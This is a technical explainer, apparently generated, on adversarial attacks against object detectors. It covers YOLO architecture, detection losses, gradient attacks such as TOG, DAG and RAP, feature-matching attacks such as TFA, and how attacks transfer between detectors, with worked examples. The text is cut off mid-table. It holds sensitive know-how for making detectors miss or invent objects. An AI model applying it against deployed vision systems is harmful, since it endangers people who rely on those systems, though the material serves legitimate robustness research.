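# Feature-space guidance in adversarial attacks on object detectors

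## Detector features, detection losses and adversarial examples

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class label ("car", "person") and a confidence score. An adversarial attack on a detector is a deliberate change to the image, often too small for a person to notice, that makes this list wrong, so that objects are missing, false ones appear, or a dog is labelled as a cat. Most attackers compute how the detector's final predictions respond to each pixel and change the pixels accordingly. Feature-space guidance instead targets feature maps, the intermediate arrays of numbers that a detector computes between the image and the boxes. The attacker alters the image until these arrays resemble ones chosen in advance, such as those from a different photograph.

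Attacks on intermediate features appeal mainly because they may transfer between detectors. An attacker with no access to the detector in someone else's camera can compute the change on their own detector and hope that it works on both, and intermediate features may have more in common across detectors than final losses do. Much of the published work tests this on YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a family of fast detectors that predict all their boxes in one pass over the image. In *Ultralytics YOLO26*, Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) call it the most widely deployed real-time detector family in industry, but they develop it at the company Ultralytics, so their claim is not neutral.

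### One image through a YOLO detector

A colour photograph of 640 × 640 pixels enters the network as an array of 3 × 640 × 640 numbers, ordered by colour channel, height and width. The backbone, the first and largest part of the detector, passes this array through a stack of convolutional layers, which slide small filters across it. Some layers move their filters two positions at a time, and each of these halves the height and width. Three halvings give a feature map of 80 × 80 cells, four give 40 × 40 and five give 20 × 20. The stride of a feature map is the number of input pixels per cell along one side, so these three maps have strides of 8, 16 and 32.

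As the grids shrink, the number of channels usually grows. *YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018) lists 256, 512 and 1,024 channels at the three strides, so the maps for this photograph are 256 × 80 × 80, 512 × 40 × 40 and 1,024 × 20 × 20. Other models have fewer channels. *Task-Sensitive Geometry of Representation Transfer for Object Detection under Image Degradation* (Pham, 2026) uses the stride-16 map of YOLO11s, the small model of the 2024 release. That map has 256 channels, or 409,600 numbers for one 640-pixel image. Ultralytics has published its detectors in several sizes since YOLOv5, scaling depth and width together, so two models with the same version number can have differently shaped maps at the same stride.

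The neck then combines the three maps, because a detector needs both the coarse maps, which carry more information about what an object is, and the fine maps, which locate it more exactly. In YOLOv3, the neck enlarges the coarsest map by a factor of two and joins it to a finer map from earlier in the network along the channel dimension, then repeats this at the next finer scale. Later versions also pass information back from fine to coarse maps. The neck again outputs three maps at strides 8, 16 and 32, but each now depends on several backbone layers.

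The head makes a prediction at each of the 80² + 40² + 20² = 8,400 cells in the mixed maps. In Ultralytics detectors since YOLOv8, each cell yields one candidate, with four numbers for the box and one score per class. COCO, the standard benchmark of everyday photographs, has 80 classes, so the output for one image is an array of 84 × 8,400. YOLOv3 makes three candidates per cell and adds one more number to each, for a total of 25,200 candidates of 85 numbers at this image size. *Daedalus* (2019), a paper on attacks against the removal of duplicate boxes, reports 10,647 candidates for YOLOv3 at 416 pixels.

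Nearly all of these candidates are background, and several neighbouring cells tend to respond to the same object. Ordinary software outside the network first drops every candidate below a confidence threshold. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then keeps the most confident box, deletes the others that overlap it too much, and repeats the process with the next most confident box that remains. The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. These cut-offs matter to an attacker because, with a confidence threshold of 0.25, lowering an object's score from 0.26 to 0.24 removes it from the output entirely.

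### What a detection loss adds up

Training needs one number for how wrong a set of predictions is, and most attackers borrow it. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, write the general form as a sum of three terms:

$$L_{det} = L_{box} + L_{class} + L_{obj}$$

The box term measures how far the predicted coordinates lie from the true ones, and the class term penalises wrong labels. The objectness term penalises errors in a separate score for whether a candidate contains any object. YOLOv3 uses squared error for the coordinates and independent yes-or-no classifiers for objectness and for each class.

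YOLOv8 and its successors have no objectness output, and the class scores do that work too. The Ultralytics documentation of the current detection head lists one branch of layers for boxes and one for classes, with nothing between them. YOLOv8 also brought in a different way of predicting boxes, the distribution focal loss (DFL). For each of the four sides, the head outputs scores $z$ over $K$ possible distances, usually 16, and the distance is their weighted average:

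$$d = \sum_{i=0}^{K-1} i \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(z)_i$$

DFL increases the raw box output from 4 numbers per cell to 64. It also limits the distance from the cell to each side of the box to 15 strides, or 480 pixels on the coarsest map. YOLO26 drops DFL and predicts the four distances directly, with a plain absolute-error loss.

Training must assign candidate predictions to objects before it can compute any loss term. YOLOv3 assigns one candidate to each object. YOLO26 has two heads on the same neck. According to Jocher and colleagues, the one-to-many head matches up to ten candidates to each object, while the one-to-one head shortlists seven and keeps one. Training minimises a weighted sum of the two heads' losses, gradually shifting the weight from the one-to-many head to the one-to-one head. At inference, the default is the one-to-one head, which returns at most 300 boxes of six numbers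 each and needs no NMS. An attacker who differentiates the one-to-many loss is therefore targeting predictions that the deployed detector may never output, so a paper that attacks YOLO26 should report which head supplied the gradient.

### What changes between versions

Ultralytics describes every version as the same sequence of backbone, neck and head, with certain stages replaced. The table lists the replacements that could plausibly affect transfer.

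| Version | Backbone blocks | Anchors | Objectness output | Attention | Duplicate removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (2018) | Residual (Darknet-53) | Three per cell | Yes | None | NMS |
| YOLOv5 (2020) | CSP | Three per cell (original head) | Yes (original head) | None | NMS |
| YOLOv8 (2023) | C2f | None | No | None | NMS |
| YOLO11 (2024) | C3k2 | None | No | C2PSA | NMS |
| YOLOv12 (2025) | C3k2, then R-ELAN | None | No | Area attention | NMS |
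| YOLO26 (2026) | C3k2, as in YOLO11 | None | No | C2PSA, as in YOLO11 | None by default; NMS with the second head |

Anchors are preset box shapes. Redmon and Farhadi obtained nine of them by clustering the boxes in the training data, and YOLOv3 predicts how to stretch and shift the nearest one. An anchor-free head predicts the box from the cell alone.

These blocks are more alike than their names suggest. A CSP block splits its channels, runs one part through further layers and joins the parts again, and C2f and C3k2 are later variations on that pattern. *YOLOv12* (Tian, Ye and Doermann, 2025) keeps the first two backbone stages of YOLO11 and replaces the later ones with R-ELAN, a related block with an added shortcut from input to output. Its larger change is attention, which lets each position in a feature map draw on distant positions, whereas a convolution draws only on nearby ones.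 Area attention limits the computation by dividing the map into four strips and applying attention within each. YOLO11 has a lighter attention module, C2PSA. *Toward a Deeper Understanding of YOLO26* (2026), a preprint that examines YOLO26 block by block, also lists position-sensitive attention among that detector's components.

None of this shows how similar the features are. YOLOv12 shares the design of two early stages with YOLO11, but Tian and colleagues trained their own weights, and networks with the same design can compute different features.

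The same version name can also refer to models with different losses. The current Ultralytics package configures YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 with an anchor-free head, marked by the suffix "u", instead of the original head. An attack reported on "YOLOv5" may have targeted either version.

The three-map layout may not last. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (Sapkota and Karkee, 2026), a survey revised in September, describes a forthcoming YOLO27 in which the two smaller models drop the middle prediction scale and the larger ones replace the dense head with a transformer decoder. Ultralytics has not yet released the YOLO27 weights.

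### Notation

Let $x$ be the clean image, with pixel values scaled between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the perturbation, an array of the same shape. The attacked image is $x + \delta$. Layer $l$ of the detector computes the feature map $\phi_l(x)$, an array of size $C_l \times H_l \times W_l$ (channels, height, width). The attacker's target features at that layer are $\phi_l^*$. The correct boxes and labels are $y$.

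A detection-loss attack changes $L_{det}(x+\delta, y)$, while feature matching reduces a distance between $\phi_l(x+\delta)$ and $\phi_l^*$. Either quantity can change without the other. Pham studied a non-adversarial version of the problem, in which a detector for degraded images learns to imitate the features of clean ones. Detection improved on average, but the imitation made it worse for some objects. Although this was training rather than an attack, the same caution applies to attacks, because features can move closer to a target without the detections changing to match.

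### Adversarial examples and one gradient step

An adversarial example is an image $x + \delta$ on which the detector errs although $\delta$ stays within some limit. The usual limit is the largest change to any single value:

$$\max_i |\delta_i| \le \epsilon$$

This $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. A common choice is 8/255, or 8 steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale of an ordinary image file. Chow and colleagues report a maximum change of 0.031, or about 8/255, for their attack, TOG.

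Projected gradient descent is the standard way to find $\delta$. One step, for an attacker who wants to raise the loss, is

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\epsilon}\big[\,x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_t} L_{det}(x_t, y))\,\big]$$

The attacker runs the current image $x_t$ through the detector and computes the loss. Backpropagation then gives the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel. In training, it would be used to update the weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. The sign function keeps the direction of each pixel's gradient and discards its size, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient changes by the same small amount $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then clips any value outside the budget or the valid pixel range.

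Suppose a pixel starts at brightness 120, with a budget of 8 and a step of 2. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the pixel reaches 128 after four steps. A fifth step would take it to 130, but the projection returns it to 128. TOG runs ten such steps, taking about one second per image. On PASCAL VOC, a benchmark with 20 classes, this lowered YOLOv3's accuracy score from 83.43 to 0.56.

Replacing the plus sign with a minus makes the same step lower the loss for a wrong answer that the attacker chooses. Chow and colleagues make objects vanish by lowering the objectness loss for an image labelled as empty, and fabricate objects by raising that same loss. Both attacks have to be changed for YOLOv8 and later versions, which have no objectness term, so the attacker has to use the class scores instead. Feature matching keeps the same step and clipping, with the minus sign, but replaces the loss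 with the distance to $\phi_l^*$.

### Access and visibility

Computing the gradient in that step requires the detector's weights, so the attacker needs full, or white-box, access. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the image on one detector, the source model, and tries it on another, the victim model, without using the victim's gradients. This is usually less effective because the loss gradient depends on the source's own weights and head. In the TOG experiment, images computed on one YOLOv3 lowered the score of a YOLOv3 with a different backbone only from 71.84 to 60.13. An attack can also weaken on the same detector if the input size changes. When Chow and colleagues computed the attack at 416 pixels and fed the resized images to the detector at 352, its score was 25.26, compared with 0.56 at 416.

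Attacks also differ in how visible they are. A perturbation with a small limit on the maximum change alters nearly every pixel slightly. A patch changes one region by any amount and leaves most of the image alone, so it is plainly visible, and someone could print it and place it in a scene. If $M$ is a mask equal to 1 inside the region and 0 outside, and $p$ is the patch, the attacked image is $(1-M)\odot x + M \odot p$, where $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Either kind of attack can be optimized with a detection loss or a feature objective, and either can be white-box or transferred.

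Comparisons between attacks mean little unless the attacks are allowed to change pixels by the same amount. Chow and colleagues compared four attacks computed on Faster R-CNN, an older two-stage detector, and found that UEA, whose objective includes a term that distorts features, transferred best. They attribute its advantage to larger pixel changes, which reached 0.343, eleven times as much as TOG's. The result is therefore not clear evidence for feature attacks.

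### Two ways to score an attack

Mean average precision (mAP) is the standard accuracy score for detectors, and the figures above are mAP in per cent. For each class, the calculation ranks all predicted boxes across the test set by confidence. A box is correct if its IoU with a real object not yet matched passes a threshold such as 0.5. At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. Average precision is the mean precision over evenly spaced levels of recall, and mAP is the mean of average precision over classes. The COCO version also averages over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. A lower mAP on attacked images means a stronger attack, provided the mAP on clean images is also reported for comparison.

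Attack success rate (ASR) measures how often an attack achieves its goal, so its definition depends on that goal. Chow and colleagues use three definitions. For vanishing attacks, ASR is the share of originally detected objects that no longer have a box. For fabrication attacks, it is the share of images in which the number of boxes increases. For mislabelling attacks, it is the share of detected objects that keep their box but take on the intended wrong label.

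Attack success rate and mAP can disagree completely. Suppose a detector is given ten photographs with one dog in each, and it finds every dog with confidence 0.9 and returns nothing else. Its mAP is 100%. An attack then lowers all ten scores to 0.2, and the application displays only boxes above 0.25. No dog is displayed, so the attack's success rate is 100%. But an evaluator who computes mAP from all boxes down to a confidence of 0.01 still gets 100%, because the ten boxes are correct and no wrong box ranks above them. Within a class, mAP depends only on the order of the boxes, a property Redmon and Farhadi complained about in 2018.

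mAP can also fall while the vanishing rate stays at zero. If the ten dogs keep their confidence of 0.9 and the attack adds one false dog to each photograph at 0.95, no real dog disappears, so the vanishing rate is zero. But the first ten boxes in the ranking are wrong, and precision climbs only to 10 out of 20 by the end of the list. mAP therefore falls to 50% under the usual interpolation, which credits each level of recall with the best precision reached at that level or further down the list. The same attack would have a fabrication rate of 100%. An ASR is therefore hard to interpret without its goal, its confidence threshold and what it counts, and two papers that both report "ASR" may have measured different things.

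## How a feature objective differs from a detection-loss objective

A detection-loss attack needs either a wrong answer to move towards or a right answer to move away from. TOG (targeted adversarial objectness gradient), the source of most of the figures above, has four versions that differ in this choice. Chow and colleagues build all four from the attacked detector's own training loss.

| Goal | Labels put into the loss | Loss terms | What the attacker does |
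|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | Correct boxes and classes | Objectness, box, class | Raises the loss |
| Vanishing | None, as for an empty image | Objectness | Lowers the loss |
| Fabrication | None, as for an empty image | Objectness | Raises the loss |
| Mislabelling | Correct boxes, wrong classes | Objectness, box, class | Lowers the loss |

The objectness term explains why an empty label set is so useful. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, an earlier technical report on the same attack, write it out for YOLOv3. Let $C_i$ be the objectness score of candidate $i$, and let $m_i$ be 1 if training would assign a real object to that candidate and 0 otherwise. Then

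$$L_{obj} = -\sum_i \big[\, m_i \log C_i + \lambda\,(1-m_i)\log(1-C_i) \,\big]$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much background counts. In an image labelled as empty, every $m_i$ is 0 and only the second part remains. Lowering it pushes the scores of all 10,647 candidates of a 416-pixel image towards 0, and raising it pushes them all towards 1.

The box and class terms carry the same factor $m_i$, so they disappear too. The technical report's definition of vanishing, which uses the full loss, is therefore equivalent in practice to the later paper's, which uses objectness alone. The definitions of fabrication do differ. The technical report's fabrication attack raises the full loss for the objects that the detector originally found, which raises background scores but also lowers the real objects' scores and moves their boxes out of place.

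On PASCAL VOC, the technical report's vanishing attack lowered YOLOv3's mAP from 83.43 to 0.31, and its fabrication attack lowered it to 1.41. Its mislabelling attack lowered mAP to 4.58 when the target was the class the detector ranked second for each object, and to 1.73 when the target was the least likely class. These figures do not measure how often the detector assigned the intended label.

### Output attacks before and after TOG

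Two older attacks, DAG and RAP, apply only to detectors that work in two stages. Faster R-CNN, for example, first runs a region proposal network, which suggests boxes that may contain something, and then classifies each proposal. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, introduced DAG (Dense Adversary Generation). They give each proposal $n$ a random wrong class $l'_n$ alongside its correct class $l_n$ and lower

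$$\sum_n \big[ f_{l_n} - f_{l'_n} \big]$$

where $f$ is a class score before the softmax turns it into a probability. A proposal leaves the sum once the detector misclassifies it, and the attack stops after 150 steps at most. One version of Faster R-CNN fell from 69.14 to 5.92 mAP. When Xie and colleagues randomly rearranged the values of the same perturbations, the detector still scored 68.68, so the damage came from the pattern and not from the amount of noise.

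RAP (Robust Adversarial Perturbation) applies its loss one stage earlier, at the proposal network. In *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2018) argued that losses on final predictions depend on the particular model. They attacked the proposal network because many detectors of the time shared it. Their loss lowers the logarithm of each good proposal's confidence and pulls its predicted box offsets towards 100,000, a value far too large to be correct. YOLO has no proposal network, so neither attack can run on it.

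Some recent attacks still use output losses. *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) presents AFOG, an attack whose loss is the sum of a box term and a class term. Each term compares the detector's predictions on the clean and attacked images. The novelty is a learned map that multiplies the perturbation pixel by pixel, concentrating it where it does the most harm. Ten steps lowered one version of DETR, a transformer-based detector, from 42.1 to 4.1 mAP on COCO.

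AFOG and *NumbOD* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) are both detection-loss attacks, although both papers use the word "feature". The abstract of the AFOG paper describes its two terms as "feature loss", but the equations contain only predicted boxes and classes. *NumbOD* uses "features" to mean the boxes and class scores that the detector outputs.

### The two gradients

Suppose the attacker picks a layer $l$ of the source model. The layers up to $l$ turn the image into the feature map $\phi_l(x+\delta)$, and everything after them, written here as $\psi$, turns the feature map into predictions. If $l$ is in the backbone, $\psi$ includes the neck as well as the head. The chain rule splits the detection-loss gradient at that layer:

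$$\nabla_\delta L_{det} = J_\phi^{\top}\; J_\psi^{\top}\; \frac{\partial L_{det}}{\partial \psi}$$

$J_\phi$ is the Jacobian that gives how much each feature changes when each pixel changes slightly. $J_\psi$ is the Jacobian that gives how much each prediction changes when each feature changes slightly. Backpropagation works through the product from right to left. It starts with the sensitivity of the loss to each prediction, converts this into a sensitivity to each feature through the source model's later layers, and then converts that into a sensitivity to each pixel.

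For feature matching, the usual objective is a weighted squared distance. Let $k$ run over all the numbers in the feature map, with a weight $w_k$ for each:

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k w_k\big(\phi_{l,k}(x+\delta)-\phi^*_{l,k}\big)^2$$

Its gradient is

$$\nabla_\delta D = J_\phi^{\top}\; W\,\big(\phi_l(x+\delta)-\phi_l^*\big)$$

where $W$ is the diagonal matrix of the weights. The product $J_\psi^{\top}\,\partial L_{det}/\partial\psi$ has gone, and a weighted difference between present and target features stands in its place. Both signals have the same shape, 409,600 numbers for the stride-16 map of YOLO11s. If a feature is at 1.2, its target is 0.2 and its weight is 1, the signal for that feature is 1.0. The attacker subtracts the gradient, so the feature goes down.

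Because $J_\phi$ appears in both gradients, feature matching still depends on the source model's weights up to layer $l$. A victim model with different early layers may compute quite different features from the same pixels.

### What leaves the gradient

The most obvious difference is that a feature objective leaves out the detection head's weights. Take a single cell whose objectness is $C=\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range 0 to 1, and $z = h\cdot\phi$ is the sum of the cell's features $\phi$ weighted by the head's weights $h$. For the vanishing loss $-\log(1-C)$, the gradient with respect to the features is $C\,h$. The attack therefore pushes this cell's features along $-h$, a direction that is set by the source model and is the same for every image. A real YOLO head has several layers, so the direction changes from image to image, but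 the source model's weights still determine it.

The direction of feature matching, from $\phi$ to $\phi^*$, does not involve the head $h$. An attacker can bring $h$ into the objective through the weights $w_k$. *Object-fabrication Targeted Attack for Object Detection* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) does this by weighting each channel by the gradient of a class score.

Saturated scores also stop mattering under a feature objective. A sigmoid is nearly flat close to 0 and 1, so some detection losses produce very small gradients for the predictions that an attacker wants to change. When an attack raises $-\log C$ for a correctly detected object, the derivative with respect to the logit $z$ is $C-1$, which has size 0.5 at $C=0.5$ but only 0.001 at $C=0.999$. TOG keeps only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so small values do not slow it down. However, they do affect the sign, because one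 object at $C=0.5$ has as much weight in the total gradient as 500 objects at $C=0.999$.

Whether the gradient saturates depends on the loss. In a vanishing attack, the derivative is the confidence $C$, so the most confident detections contribute most. In TOG's later fabrication attack, a background candidate with confidence 0.001 contributes almost nothing. RAP's derivative is $1-s$ for a proposal of confidence $s$, so the most confident proposals, which most need suppressing, contribute least. DAG prevents this by using scores from before the softmax, which shows that an attacker can avoid saturation without using features.

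Matching predictions to objects is harder to fix in an output loss. The factor $m_i$ in the YOLOv3 loss depends on this matching, and the right candidates can change as the image changes. Xie and colleagues found that after an attack on one set of proposals, Faster R-CNN could generate new ones on the perturbed image and classify them correctly. They therefore raised the proposal network's overlap threshold for removing duplicates from 0.70 to 0.90, which increased the number of proposals attacked per image from about 300 to about 3,000.

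Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Generic and Controllable Attacks Against Object Detection*, describe the same instability in newer detectors and a second problem, that objects with many proposals crowd out objects with few. Their attack, LGP, gives every object a fixed number of candidates and finds the best matches again at each step. Feature matching doesn't need to select or match candidates because it compares each cell of the feature map with the same cell of the target, whether or not an object is there. It also doesn't use the labels $y$.

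### What the attacker gives up

The vanishing loss consists only of objectness scores, so when it falls, the scores have fallen. A smaller feature distance does not guarantee lower scores. Suppose a head computes its score from only the first of two features, the clean features are $(2, 3)$, and the target is $(2, 0)$. Matching the target exactly reduces the distance from 3 to 0 but leaves the score unchanged. If a cell has 256 channels and one linear score, its features can move in 255 independent directions without affecting that score. A detector has many scores and several nonlinear layers, which leave fewer such directions, but an attacker cannot assume that the move toward a chosen target avoids them.

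The perturbation budget makes this worse because it usually keeps the features well short of the target, and a point halfway between the features of a dog and those of an empty road need not have half the dog score. The attacker therefore still has to run the complete detector to learn whether the detections have changed. TOG can stop as soon as the detections meet its goal, whereas a falling $D$ provides no clear stopping point.

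An attacker can specify a wrong answer for an output loss with an empty set or a class number, but a feature-space target requires choosing a layer, the weights and several hundred thousand target values. According to *Carpet-bombing patch* (2022), early attacks on image classifiers that used feature-space targets were sensitive to the choice of target and worked less well on larger models and datasets.

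### The overfitting argument

The main reason to accept these drawbacks is the claim that output losses overfit the source model. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021) make this claim most clearly, for image classifiers, in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have…*. They argue that an attack on the output layer is fitted to the source model's exact decision boundaries, the surfaces where its prediction changes. The victim model has different boundaries, so this precision doesn't help against it. An attack on intermediate features doesn't rely on those boundaries and instead alters combinations of features that both models may have learned.

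They call this a hypothesis, and their experiment supports it only in part. They trained source and victim classifiers on separate sets of ImageNet classes and gave both kinds of attack ten steps and a budget of 16/255. They also chose the layers for the feature attack without using the victims, which matters because including the victims in that search would inflate the apparent transfer. The feature attack appeared stronger, but it also used extra classifiers trained to recognise each class from intermediate features, and it rewarded moving away from the clean image's features. The two attacks therefore differed in more than where in the network the objective was computed. The group's earlier paper, *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack Transferability* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020), reports up to ten times the targeted success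 of other transfer methods in some tests where the source and victim had different training data.

*Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) comes closer to showing overfitting directly. In its plots for an example that failed to transfer, the perturbation sits on a sharp peak of the source classifier's loss but barely raises the victim's loss. The paper keeps the output loss and instead fine-tunes the source to imitate another model's predictions. The perturbations then lie in flatter regions of the loss surface and transfer better. Changing the objective is therefore only one possible response to overfitting to the source.

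There is also reason to doubt the premise, because well-trained classifiers may have similar decision boundaries. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020), which itself proposes a feature attack, cites 2017 work that found this. The source model's boundary would then be a fair guide to the victim's, and an attacker who ignored it would lose useful information.

The evidence from detectors is mixed. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024) tests an attack built on DETR's intermediate losses. The attack transferred well to other DETR variants but poorly to Faster R-CNN, and the paper attributes this gap to their different loss functions. The result is as expected from the overfitting argument, but the two detector families differ in much more than their losses.

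RAP shows that moving the objective slightly earlier in the network may not be enough to make perturbations transfer between detectors. Perturbations computed on a Faster R-CNN with a VGG16 backbone lowered that detector from 59.2 to 5.1 mAP, but lowered one with a ResNet-101 backbone only from 63.5 to 52.7. RAP's loss still passes through the proposal network's output layer, and the backbones differ, so either could explain the weak transfer. TOG's adversarial images from Faster R-CNN hardly affected two SSD detectors, even though these also use VGG16.

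*Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) reports contrary evidence. Its adversarial images, computed by attacking the boxes predicted by YOLOv8x, succeeded in 80% of cases against Faster R-CNN, 84% against RetinaNet and 74% against a detector with a Swin Transformer backbone. These success rates are not directly comparable with the falls in mAP above, but they are hard to reconcile with the strong version of the argument, that an objective computed from one detector's output should fail on detectors this different.

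### One backbone and two victim heads

A small calculation shows what the argument depends on. In this example, the source and two victims share exactly the same backbone and differ only in their heads. Each head computes one confidence score as a weighted sum of two features, and the source head has weights $(1, 0)$. For simplicity, the attacker can move the features in any direction, up to a distance of 1 in feature space. A real budget limits pixel changes instead, and $J_\phi$ makes some feature movements much easier than others.

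The loss attack lowers the source's score as fast as possible, so it moves the features by $(-1, 0)$. For matching, let the clean features be $(3, 1)$ and the target $(1, -1)$. The displacement from the clean features to the target is $(-2, -2)$, so a movement of length 1 towards the target is $(-0.71, -0.71)$. Any head's score changes by the dot product of its weights and the movement. Under matching, for example, victim A's score changes by $0.6\times(-0.71)+0.8\times(-0.71)\approx-0.99$.

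| Head | Weights | Score lost to the loss attack | Score lost to matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Victim A | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Victim B | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.80 | 0.14 |

The loss attack necessarily does best on the source, because it uses the best possible direction for that head. Matching does much better against victim A, which relies heavily on the second feature. The source gives that feature no weight, so the loss attack doesn't change it. Victim B gives the second feature a negative weight, so lowering it raises B's score and cancels most of the benefit from lowering the first.

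The choice of target determines which victim's score falls. With a target of $(1, 3)$ instead, matching moves the features by $(-0.71, 0.71)$, which lowers victim B's score by 0.99 and raises victim A's by 0.14. Each target beats the loss attack on exactly half of all possible victim heads of length 1, so leaving out the source's head brings no advantage by itself. Matching helps only if the victim's score depends more on the direction of the target than on the direction the source's head would have supplied.

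Real victims also have their own backbones, so the same pixels move their features differently. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (September 2026), a study of classifiers that detect faked faces, similarly found that transfer depends heavily on the relationship between source and victim and cannot be described as a property of the attack or the victim alone. The study did not measure gradients or features, so it does not show whether misaligned directions of this kind are the cause. It warns that tests with a single source can give a false sense of robustness. A test with a single victim would be just as misleading in the calculation above, where the same matching step scores 0.99 on one head and 0.14 on the other.

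## Matching features to a chosen target

Attackers usually take their target features from a second photograph, the guide image. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, introduced this approach for image classifiers, networks that give one label to a whole photograph. They showed that changes too small to notice could make one photograph's internal features imitate those of another. If $x_g$ is the guide image, their objective, which *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) restates, is

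$$\min_\delta \big\| \phi_l(x+\delta) - \phi_l(x_g) \big\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_i|\delta_i| < \epsilon$$

The guide's features serve as the target $\phi_l^*$, so the attacker does not have to design hundreds of thousands of target values. The attacker chooses a guide and a layer but does not specify a label. If the features come close enough to those of a photograph of a dog, the layers after $l$ should produce the label "dog". Sabour and colleagues also converted the perturbed image's features back into a picture. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of attacks and defences, the reconstructed pictures resembled the guide. This suggests that the attack carried over much of the guide's content as well as changing the label.

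Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, used the same kind of distance to push classifiers towards a chosen class. According to Gao, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment*, the attacker using that method collects random photographs of the intended class and picks as the guide the one whose features are furthest from those of the image under attack.

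Copying a whole feature map makes less sense for a detector. A photograph of a dog usually also shows a floor, some furniture and perhaps a person, and the detector's features represent all of them. An attacker who wants the detector to report a dog does not need to copy the features of the rest of the scene.

### The targeted feature attack

Zhang and colleagues designed their targeted feature attack, TFA, to copy only the features of the target object, such as a dog, and not the rest of its image. TFA aims to make a detector report an object of a chosen class in any image, including one with no objects. TOG's mislabelling attack cannot do this when the detector finds no objects, because it needs a detected object to relabel.

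The attacker first runs the guide image through the detector and stores its feature map $\phi^*$. Zhang and colleagues do not name the layer they used, which makes the experiment hard to repeat on a detector with dozens of candidate layers. Their formula uses a single feature map, and an objective over several would also need a weight for each layer.

Next, each channel $c$ receives a weight that depends on how much it supports the target class. Let $y_t$ be the detector's confidence in class $t$ on the guide image, and let $i$ and $j$ give a cell's row and column. The channel weight is

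$$a_c = \max\Big(0,\; \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y_t}{\partial \phi^*_{c,ij}}\Big)$$

The derivative measures how much the dog score would rise if that feature rose slightly. Averaging over the $H \times W$ cells gives one number per channel, and the attacker sets negative averages to zero. The idea comes from Grad-CAM, which shows which parts of an image a network relies on. A very high dog score may saturate, which shrinks every weight by the same factor. This does little harm here because the attack uses only the sign of the final gradient.

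A second weight marks where the object is. Zhang and colleagues assume that features are much larger on objects than on background, and use the guide's positive activations directly:

$$s_{c,ij} = \max(0,\; \phi^*_{c,ij})$$

The loss multiplies both weights by the difference between current and target features, squares the result and adds it up over all channels and cells:

$$L_{TFA} = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{c,i,j}\big[a_c\, s_{c,ij}\,\big(\phi_{c,ij}(x+\delta)-\phi^*_{c,ij}\big)\big]^2$$

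The attacker lowers this loss by projected gradient descent. Zhang and colleagues ran 80 steps of size 1 and let each pixel change by at most 16 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale, twice the common limit of 8. A pixel can reach its limit in 16 steps, which leaves 64 for changing direction. The guide's features and both sets of weights stay fixed.

### One weighted distance in numbers

Suppose a feature map has three channels and a single row of two cells, and the average gradients of the dog score are 0.5 for channel A, 0.1 for channel B and −0.3 for channel C. The average for channel C becomes zero.

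| Channel and cell | Guide | Current | Channel weight | Spatial weight | Weighted difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, left | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | −2.0 | 4.00 |
| A, right | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, left | 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| B, right | 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.36 |
| C, left | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| C, right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The squares add up to 4.37, and dividing by the two cells gives a loss of about 2.19, 92% of which comes from channel A in the left cell. Without weights, the squared differences would add up to 27, and channel C would account for 17 of them. The attack would then mainly adjust a channel that lowers the dog score.

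The loss squares the weights, which widens the relative differences between them. A-left and B-right both fall short of the guide by 2, and their combined weights are 1.0 and 0.9 ÷ 3 = 0.3. A-left's weight is about 3.3 times larger, but its loss gradient is about 11 times larger.

In the A-right row, the current feature is 1 and the guide's is 0, but the difference adds nothing to the loss because the spatial weight is zero. TFA therefore adds the guide's active features without removing features where the guide has none. This suits an attacker who wants to add a dog, but making a real dog disappear would require different weights, since the features to suppress may lie where an empty guide is inactive.

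### Results on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv5

Zhang and colleagues tested TFA on 1,000 images from COCO and 1,000 from BDD100K, a dataset of driving scenes. They attacked each image once per target class, with eight classes for COCO and six for BDD100K, using one randomly chosen guide per class. An attack succeeded if the detector then reported the target object at a confidence threshold of 0.5.

They had no existing attack with the same goal to compare with, so they altered TOG to raise the objectness and target-class scores together, and called this version TOG-F. The table gives average success rates as percentages.

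| Test | Faster R-CNN, TOG-F | Faster R-CNN, TFA | YOLOv5, TOG-F | YOLOv5, TFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
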